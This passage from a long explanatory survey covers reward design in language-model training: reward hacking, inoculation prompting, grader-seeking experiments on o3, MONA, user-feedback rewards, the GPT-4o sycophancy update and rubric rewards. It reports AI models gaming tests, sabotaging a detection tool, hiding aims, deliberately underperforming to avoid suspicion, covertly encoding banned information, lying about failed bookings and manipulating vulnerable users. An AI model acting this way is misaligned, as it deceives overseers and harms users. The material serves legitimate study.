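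Another possible cause is contamination, meaning that test problems appeared in the pretraining data. The model may then have memorised some of the answers, and almost any training that makes its output more consistent could lead it to give those answers more often. This is a particular concern with Qwen models, which many of these experiments use.

A checker's verdicts may still be useful, but a higher benchmark score after RLVR doesn't prove that they caused the gain. A better test uses problems written after the model's pretraining ended. It trains one copy of the model with real rewards and another with random ones, and credits the verdicts only with the difference in score between the two.

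## How outcome rewards go wrong

On coding tasks, RLVR rewards the policy when its program passes the tests. No set of tests covers everything the program has to do, so a trick that makes the tests pass gets the same reward as a correct program. Using such a trick is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. Reward hacking resembles the over-optimisation of a reward model, except that the checker may be working exactly as written.

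OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there instead of finishing the race. Although it caught fire and hit other boats, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

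The boat's points were a shaping reward, one given along the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the reward for each step equals the change in some measure of progress (DeepMind, 2020). If the boat had earned points for getting closer to the finish and lost them for moving away, a full circle would have earned nothing. OpenAI suggested instead having people judge the agent's attempts, since anyone watching the boat for a few seconds could see that it wasn't racing.

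Training increases reward hacking most on problems where honest attempts usually fail, so harder problems need better tests. Suppose 1% of a policy's attempts at a programming problem game the tests, and 95% of those pass. With β = 0.2, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the weight of every passing attempt by e⁵, about 148. The share of attempts that game the tests rises from 1% to 3% if 30% of honest attempts pass, but to 55% if only 0.1% do, because nearly all the passing attempts are then gamed.

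### How often coding models game their tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted how often OpenAI's o3 model exploited loopholes in its tests, for example by tampering with the scoring code or finding a stored answer (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR found this in 39 of 128 runs (30%). On HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks, it found this in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). The model could see the scoring function in many of the RE-Bench tasks, which may explain much of the difference. When METR described this behaviour to o3 and asked whether it fitted the user's intentions, the model answered no ten times out of ten, so it probably did not exploit the loopholes because it misunderstood the request.

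*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects cheating without anyone having to judge each run. It takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written description. No program can satisfy both, so a model that passes must have ignored the description or tampered with the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version, built from real software repositories. Stricter instructions reduced the rate, and hiding the tests from the model brought it close to zero. Cheating is the only way to pass these tasks, so the 76% doesn't estimate how often GPT-5 cheats on ordinary work.

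In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied two checkpoints, or saved copies, from an o3 training run without safety training. On tasks designed to reveal whether a model targets its grader, the checkpoints targeted it in 39% to 42% of transcripts but wrote about it in only 30% to 32%. A monitor that looked for reasoning about the grader would have missed at least some cases.

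High scores are also an unreliable sign of cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### From gamed tests to other misconduct

A model that learns to game coding tests may be learning a narrow trick, or something that also affects its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers further trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to game tests. They then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments that came from Anthropic's own training and that they knew a model could exploit.

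The model learned to exploit its outcome rewards, and at about the same point it began to do worse on every test of misconduct, though its training had included none of that misconduct. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

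Ordinary RLHF solved only part of the problem. After training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three other changes helped more:

- preventing the reward hacking in the first place
- using a wider range of situations in the RLHF stage
- telling the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable, which the researchers call inoculation prompting

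Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it may game the tests, cut the final misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model still gamed the tests in more than 99% of attempts. This suggests that the spread from cheating to other misconduct depends largely on whether the prompt allowed the cheating. Rewarding a model for cheating against instructions teaches it to break rules, but if the prompt permits the cheating, the model learns mainly to follow the prompt.

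The researchers taught the model the tricks and chose environments where they worked, so the experiment shows what can follow from reward hacking but not how often ordinary training leads to it. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suspects that inoculation prompting may reinforce the pursuit of reward and merely tie it to particular environments. Its success in lowering misconduct on a fixed set of tests can't rule this out. If Puria is right, the problem would return in a deployment that resembled those environments.

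### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. The boat hacked its reward without any concept of reward, while a coding model is only reward-seeking if it avoids tampering with the tests just because a grader would probably notice.

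The second case is hard to detect because the model does what the developer wanted. Adding more varied training tasks may not help. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model scores as well as one that aims to do the task itself, so training does not favour one over the other.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. In simplified form, their method has three steps.

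1. Fine-tune one copy of a model on synthetic documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on matching documents that swap the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so.

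In the main task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

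Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty multiplied the model's odds of breaking its promise by about 2 at the earlier checkpoint and 68 at the later one. The later checkpoint already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing changed little, and the large change came from the documents about honesty. Those documents also described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished, so the model was honest when it expected the grader to reward honesty, even against the leadership's wishes.

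Later checkpoints might simply absorb documents better, so the researchers tested this with harmless preferences about coding style, such as whether to write loops in a longer or shorter form. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the effect changed comparatively little. If the models were only absorbing documents better, both effects should have grown.

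They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Training a model to cheat on tests seems to make it more responsive to graders in general, which fits Anthropic's finding that the effects of reward hacking spread to other behaviour.

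The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. This was a course project on a model with a different training history, so it doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it does suggest that RLVR alone isn't enough to produce the effect and that the amount or variety of training may matter. The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, so their figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

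### Why a trait spreads during training

Whether a trait spreads depends on how much reward it brings and how common it already is. Suppose a policy shows some trait in a share p of its attempts. Those attempts earn R₁ on average and the others R₀. If each round of training multiplies an attempt's probability by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the share changes by about

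η · p(1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀)

Biologists use the same rule, the replicator equation, for inherited traits. The last factor is the trait's advantage, and p(1 − p) makes the spread slow at first. With η = 0.1 and an advantage of 0.2, a trait at 1% gains 0.02 percentage points per round, while a trait at 50% gains 0.5, or 25 times as much. A developer who checks for a trait early in training may therefore see almost nothing. A trait can also spread without causing the reward. If attempts that mention the grader also happen to be more careful, rewarding the careful attempts will make mentions of the grader more common too.

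This covers one kind of task, but in real training a change learned on one task can carry over to others, which favours traits that are useful everywhere. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick for earning reward, while reasoning about the grader works on every kind. Suppose also that each trick starts out 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader, and that each batch of training doubles the odds of whatever earned reward.

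| Training | Growth of each trick | Growth of reasoning about the grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 batches on one kind of task | 65,536-fold | 65,536-fold | The trick is still 1,000 times as common |
| 8 batches on each of two kinds | 256-fold | 65,536-fold | Each trick is about 4 times as common |
| 4 batches on each of four kinds | 16-fold | 65,536-fold | Reasoning about the grader is about 4 times as common |

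Each row has the same total amount of training. The example assumes that reasoning about the grader transfers perfectly between tasks and that the tricks don't transfer at all, so real effects should be weaker.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to dominate. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the required variety by roughly the same factor.

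Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Varied training is also the usual way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks, so developers who use it for that purpose may encourage reward-seeking.

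### Approving a step before its result

A reward for results encourages any strategy that produces them, including ones nobody foresaw. Such strategies can let a policy outperform its teachers, but they also led a boat-racing agent to circle in a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. Training on human judgement, by contrast, limits the policy to steps that look good to a person in advance. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) describes the simplest plausible approach to alignment as having people evaluate actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and training the system to favour the actions they rate highly. Christiano also acknowledges that consequences are hard to evaluate, and that a system could cause serious trouble before anyone detected it.

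Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow it:

r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ discounts later rewards. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's approval, a_t:

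r_t + a_t

1. The policy takes a step.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how much the step is likely to help with the whole task. The overseer doesn't wait to see what happens.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to this approval and any immediate reward.
4. The task continues, but later rewards never change the credit for earlier steps.

MONA optimises a policy only one step ahead (myopic optimisation), but the overseer thinks about the future when deciding whether to approve a step (non-myopic approval). The policy can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer approves of each step.

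In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Suppose the model's code passes demanding tests 60% of the time and trivial ones every time. Ordinary training gives writing trivial tests an average reward of 1 and writing demanding ones 0.6, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer rates the tests instead, and might give the demanding ones 0.9 and the trivial ones 0.2. The model learns to write demanding tests and, as a separate step, to pass them. In the experiment, ordinary training led the model to write tests that were too easy, while MONA avoided this and produced more correct code.

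A second experiment used loan applications. The model had to summarise each application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary. The reward came from past decisions that were biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to secretly encode the nationality in its summary and use it when making the decision. Under MONA, encoding it brought no benefit, even if the overseer didn't spot the code, because rewards for the decision didn't reach the step that wrote the summary.

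The third was a small grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode after the first box, but the agent earns more by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. Ordinary reinforcement learning found this strategy, but MONA didn't.

MONA doesn't prevent a trick that fits inside a single step, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results. An agent that writes a whole application in one step has many opportunities for such tricks. Overseers can also approve a persuasive but bad step, just as labellers can prefer a persuasive but wrong answer. The three experiments were small, and good approval is harder to give for hundreds of steps in an unfamiliar project than for two steps in a familiar one.

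MONA performs worse when the overseer doesn't recognise a good strategy. In the earlier example of two methods, the unfamiliar one worked 90% of the time and the familiar one 60%, but most experts chose the familiar one. MONA would follow the experts and lose 30 percentage points. That loss can be worth accepting if unfamiliar strategies sometimes cause serious harm. Suppose a strategy that beats the approved one on the measured result is usually a real improvement, with a value of 0.3, but is sometimes a harmful hack, with a value of −5. If more than about 6% of these strategies are hacks, and the developer can't tell which, it's better on average to stay with what people approve. If a hack did only as much harm as a real improvement does good, the threshold would be 50%.

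A less restrictive option is to reward a good result only if the policy reached it in an acceptable way. Commenters on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggest adding a reward for how well the model's reasoning follows its written principles. Training then still uses the information in the result. But Højmark and colleagues warn that written reasoning often doesn't match the final action, so a model could learn to write principled reasoning and act on something else.

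### Can users correct a bad reward?

Silver and Sutton want AI systems to keep learning from the results of their actions over long periods, which makes errors in the reward more serious. Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement-learning agents of this kind, but in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he objects to the suggestion that making them care about people is a straightforward problem with a known solution. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects failures like the boat's to "come roaring back" as such agents replace language models, because programmers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. It is harder to write code for "help this person, and don't deceive them to do it" than for a heart-rate target.

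Silver and Sutton anticipate this objection in their essay and propose letting the reward change. A user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network chooses which measurements to reward and how to weight them. If the user becomes unhappy with the results, their feedback adjusts the weights. If a health assistant improved someone's heart rate by making them anxious about food, that person would complain, and the reward would shift towards other measurements. They expect that people could correct many bad rewards this way, gradually and by trial and error.

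Byrnes replies that this is the usual way of debugging an agent, and that it eventually fails. It works while people can notice the bad behaviour and the agent can't stop them from correcting it. Suppose a harmful shortcut gets a reward of 1 if nobody notices and −2 if somebody does. When people notice 80% of the time, the average reward is −1.4, and training discourages the shortcut. If the agent finds a way to hide it and people notice only 10% of the time, the average rises to 0.7. The feedback has then trained the agent to conceal the shortcut. A larger penalty helps only until the agent gets better at hiding.

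The o3 results lend this some support, because the later checkpoint was honest mainly when it expected the grader to reward honesty. But Byrnes's argument is about agents that learn nearly everything from reinforcement, while today's language models learn much of their behaviour from human text. User feedback may work well for these models, particularly on mistakes that people notice and can undo. A fitness plan that turns out badly can be revised the following week. Feedback comes too late when an agent deletes a database or empties a bank account, so somebody has to judge those actions before the agent takes them.

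## Rewards from whole conversations and users' later behaviour

Users often correct an assistant without rating its answers, for example by rephrasing a question or deleting code it wrote. Developers can turn this behaviour into a reward that covers more than the single answer a labeller reads. Such a reward can draw on the whole conversation, what the user does afterwards, or the agent's own record across many episodes.

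| History | Example of a reward | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | Which of two complete lessons taught the topic better | Research, mostly with simulated users |
| The user's later behaviour | A heart on a message, an edit that stays in the code | Live products from Meta, OpenAI and the coding company Cursor |
| The agent's own record | How a year of an adviser's recommendations turned out | No example in those companies' accounts of their training |

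### Why the best reply can make a worse conversation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to fix a computer problem but leaves out the details. An immediate answer solves the problem 50% of the time. If the chatbot asks for the details first, it solves the problem only 40% of the time, because some users give up and the chatbot makes poor use of what the others tell it. A labeller who foresees this will prefer the immediate answer. If training later raises the 40% to 80%, asking becomes the better choice, but the old labels still rank the immediate answer higher.

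Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that raters can't judge a clarifying question without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does next. In another of their examples, a car dealer's high opening price looks like a mistake by itself but leads to a better sale. They also point out that any estimate of a turn's value goes out of date as the policy changes.

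Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), compares complete conversations.

1. The policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, with a second model playing the user.
2. A preference model, trained in advance on comparisons of complete conversations, estimates the probability that one is better than the other.
3. A value network learns to predict this result from an unfinished conversation.
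4. Training makes a turn more likely if it raised the predicted chance of winning and less likely if it lowered it.

The value of saying y at point x in a conversation is

Q(x, y) = E[ P(this conversation, once finished, beats a fresh one) − α · (KL from here on) ]

where the current policy produces both conversations and α sets the strength of the KL penalty. The fresh conversation starts from the beginning, not from x. Leaving the penalty aside, every conversation therefore starts at 50%, because the policy is competing with itself. If a tutor's dull opening lowers the chance to 20%, the opening gets −0.3. The value network thus handles credit assignment between turns, although the judge gives only one verdict per pair of conversations.

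Shani and colleagues prove that, for problems small enough to calculate exactly, MTPO converges to a policy that no other policy beats once the KL penalty is included. After t rounds, the bound on the remaining KL distance is proportional to 1/t.

They tested the method on simulated lessons in which a teacher model had to explain a topic to a student model without knowing whether the student preferred discussion, lectures or hands-on work. In the single-turn version of RLHF, the judge compared two possible replies, considering their likely effect on the lesson. In the multi-turn version, a Bradley-Terry reward model scored the finished lesson. The table shows how often Google's Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's lessons. The MTPO results are for the variant that did best.

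| Comparison | 770-million-parameter models | 3-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72% | 95% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

The first row is the cleanest test of feedback on whole conversations, because both methods fit a reward model. The benefit was small for the smaller models and large for the bigger ones. In another test, the judge saw how the lesson continued after each of two replies before choosing between them. This did no better than judging the replies immediately, possibly because the continuations came from an earlier policy. Gemini Ultra also supplied the training preferences, so the results show that MTPO produces conversations the judge prefers, not that students learn more.

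In a second task, a dealer model sold cars to a customer model. Training directly on the sale price gave an average score of 58.4. MTPO reached 57.1 using only comparisons, so withholding the prices lowered the score only slightly. But the sale price measures the dealer's success, and the dealer can raise it by misleading the customer as well as by making a good offer.

### Raters whose reactions change

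A person's reaction to a message depends on the mood that earlier messages put them in. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, add this to the theory. At each step, the reward is

r(s, u, a)

where s is what the policy can observe, a is its action and u is the rater's internal state, such as frustration or confidence that the text is making sense. The policy never observes u, which can depend on everything that has happened so far.

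Suppose half of the users who write "What next?" have just lost an hour's work and want a quick fix, while the other half are curious and want an explanation. A policy that reads only the latest message can't tell them apart, so it gives half of them the wrong kind of reply however long it trains. Kausik and colleagues prove that policies without memory can keep losing reward at a constant rate in this way. A chatbot that reads the whole conversation can often infer what the user wants, but it has the same problem when the reason is in an earlier chat that it can't see.

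They also show that reactions during an episode can save a huge number of attempts, just as a combination lock is easier to open if it clicks each time a switch is set correctly. A rating of the whole conversation therefore works best alongside feedback given during it.

Live comparisons can also reward a chatbot for giving bad answers. If it shows each user two answers and training rewards the margin by which the first one wins, the best strategy is to show one good answer and one terrible one. Kausik and colleagues prove that this simple way of reusing an ordinary algorithm always fails, and they avoid the problem by choosing both answers from policies that might still be the best.

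### Rewards that arrive after days or weeks

Some outcomes, such as whether somebody renews a subscription, appear only after many interactions. They are too rare to train a language model from scratch. Detecting a rise from 40% to 41% in the share of users who return each week takes about 38,000 users in each of two groups, at the usual thresholds for statistical significance and power. Even then, the developer learns which version of the model did better, but not which replies caused the improvement.

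Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, split learning into two levels. They use plentiful short-term feedback to train a family of policies and scarce long-term feedback only to choose among them. In a calculated example with 50 parameters, short-term data determines 49 of them, which reduces the long-term data needed by about 98%.

In their conversation experiment, the lower level was a language model that could give different weights to being helpful and being harmless. The upper level was a bandit that chose the weights for each type of user, such as a child or an expert. Another model played the user and rated every reply. After five turns, a simulated evaluator judged whether the user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. Optimising the ratings of single replies lowered satisfaction with the conversation, because replies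 that were acceptable individually added up to something harmful. Choosing the weights using the evaluator's judgment of the whole conversation gave the best result.

This is still far from a reward based on an agent's own record. The upper level chooses a setting for a series of exchanges with one user, whereas a record could show that an agent keeps making the same mistake with different users. Silver and Sutton's proposal for agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience would make such records available. Companies already use something similar when they run live tests to compare two versions of a model over thousands of conversations. But they normally use the result to decide which version to release, not to reward individual conversations.

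### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's AI chatbot on the hearts that users can leave on its messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict the chance that a message would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions during live tests.

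They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often. Ten points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts.

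The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version handled at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
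| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. If the link between hearts and retention were causal and held for such small changes, the gain would raise users' odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

Users often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in reply to a greeting, and one user who typed gibberish got a farewell every time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The tone also became more cheerful, which users may have liked. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

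### Why another Meta team avoided direct training on user signals

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from paid annotators who compared replies. They also trained models to predict what users would do, such as continue the chat within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up. They found these models unsuitable for direct optimisation in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

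- **Delayed feedback.** Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward model prefers long answers to questions.
- **Ending bias.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, so the reward model favours both.
- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The reward model can predict reactions by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
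- **Confounding context.** The reward model relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns, which the latest reply didn't cause.

The ending bias matches the farewells Han and colleagues found. The two teams disagree mainly about how to respond. Han and colleagues put a small weight on hearts and added other rewards, while Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-ups and continued chats only to help select replies for supervised training.

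This caution came partly from a failure with their twelfth version. A reward model for user conversations gave its replies a 70.7% win rate over the previous version's, but one for internal test conversations gave them only 43.7%. In live use, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning of over-optimisation.

Their reinforcement learning also scores only one reply at a time. It takes an unfinished conversation from the logs and trains the model on the next message, so it doesn't need to simulate the user.

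But user behaviour still guided the project, through seven-day live tests. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged. Keeping the versions that do well on these measures is a slow form of optimisation, and it can favour any trait that keeps people chatting, even if the chats aren't good for them.

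### Accepted and rejected code

Coding assistants get more frequent feedback. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate their reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

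0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The reward they actually use also takes account of the size of the edit. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before, with far fewer interruptions.

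A programmer can accept an edit in a second and may delete it later. Cursor's Composer, an agent that makes larger changes, learns from what users do after it edits their code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a newly trained version as often as every five hours. In a live test, training on user responses raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

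Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The developers had been discarding attempts in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so those attempts couldn't earn a negative reward, and the model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask too many clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, whereas Meta's chatbot, trained on hearts, had asked too few. If an edit that works earns 1 and one that fails earns −1, an edit with a 40% chance of working earns −0.2 on average, and asking a question earns 0.

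Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with than simulated tests do, and that each trick works like a bug report. They noticed the excess of questions because the number of edits was falling. But this works only for failures that somebody notices. Code with a hidden security hole can stay in a project for years, and a reward for edits that persist would count it as a success. The team expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result.

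### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

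The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. Its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so it doesn't prove that they alone caused the failure.

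Before release, OpenAI tested the model on a small group of users and looked at measures such as their ratings and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it. However, training had rewarded good ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because the users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

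OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days after the release, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it may not help with flattery that makes them more attached to the chatbot, because they will keep reporting that they are satisfied.

### Learning which users to mislead

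A model can also learn to treat users differently according to what earns their approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model started with ordinary safety training but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, or talked them out of the trip. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted that encouragement.

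At first, such replies could win over every simulated user. The researchers then made most of the therapy users independent people who rated harmful encouragement badly. The rest were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and their background descriptions hinted at this. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

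The majority's feedback doesn't stop the model from harming the minority here, because the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement earns 1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while good advice earns −1 from them and 1 from everyone else. Encouraging everyone earns an average of −0.96, and giving everyone good advice earns 0.96. The model earns the maximum average of 1 by encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest good advice. Adapting to different groups can keep a minority's preferences from being lost in the average, but here the same ability allowed the model to exploit a minority.

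Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a susceptible user. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harm but improved the test results. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

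The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how common it is among real users. Language models produced all the ratings, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if a few real users respond similarly.

### Whether a longer signal is a better one

Rewards that cover a longer period reveal mistakes that nobody can see at first. For example, a traveller who rates a booking at the airport knows whether it exists. Simulated hindsight improved shopping advice for the same reason, in a setting where the assistant could not change the facts about a television.

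In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, however, the assistant could influence what users did between its advice and the rating. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to get more users to try it by leaving out the risks. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows how a later rating can reward a model for changing what people do.

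A longer span also gives a model more time to influence the user. Suppose a language-learning app is rewarded when a learner returns the following week. Good lessons bring back 40% of learners, while a daily streak that people feel bad about breaking brings back 60%. The reward favours the streak, and measuring returns after a month instead may not change that. A test marked by someone outside the app would favour the lessons. MONA trains each step without using later rewards, partly to prevent such strategies, and so loses the benefits of a longer signal.

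The delay therefore matters less than whether the model can raise the reward without helping the user. A later signal is better when it reflects a fact that becomes clear over time and that the model can't alter, such as whether an airline has a record of a booking. It can be worse than an immediate rating when it measures attachment or habit, because the model has had longer to shape them. No comparable record shows whether months of conversation with a chatbot left somebody less lonely or just more dependent on it.

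## Training on tasks that no program can check

A program can use an airline's records to check whether a booking exists, but it has no such record for whether an essay is well argued or a piece of advice is wise. To train a policy on essays, advice, research reports or good conduct, developers have to base the reward on somebody's judgement. Preference comparisons are one way to do this, and the table lists four others.

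| Source of the reward | What it judges | Who or what decides | How a policy can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rubric | Each item on a list of criteria for one prompt | A person or model writes the list, and a language model checks the answer against it | Meet the criteria in name only, or add faults that the list doesn't cover |
| Written principles | Which answer better follows a general rule | People write the rules, and a language model applies them | Look as if it follows the rule |
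| A reasoning reward model | The whole answer, after working through it | A model trained on earlier judgements | Find answers that mislead the reasoning |
| Measurements chosen for a user | What happened after the answer | A network picks the measurements, and the user's feedback corrects it | Improve the measurement without serving the goal, or keep the user happy |

### Scoring an answer item by item

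Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. A second model, the judge, checked which criteria an answer met. In the simplest version, the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a known solution, this is ordinary RLVR.

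Suppose a user who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The weights below come from Gunjal and colleagues, who gave 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to pitfalls to avoid.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Avoids telling the user to stop the tablets | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
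| Suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk to the kidneys | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | 3.6 | 1.9 / 3.6 = 0.53 | 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72 |

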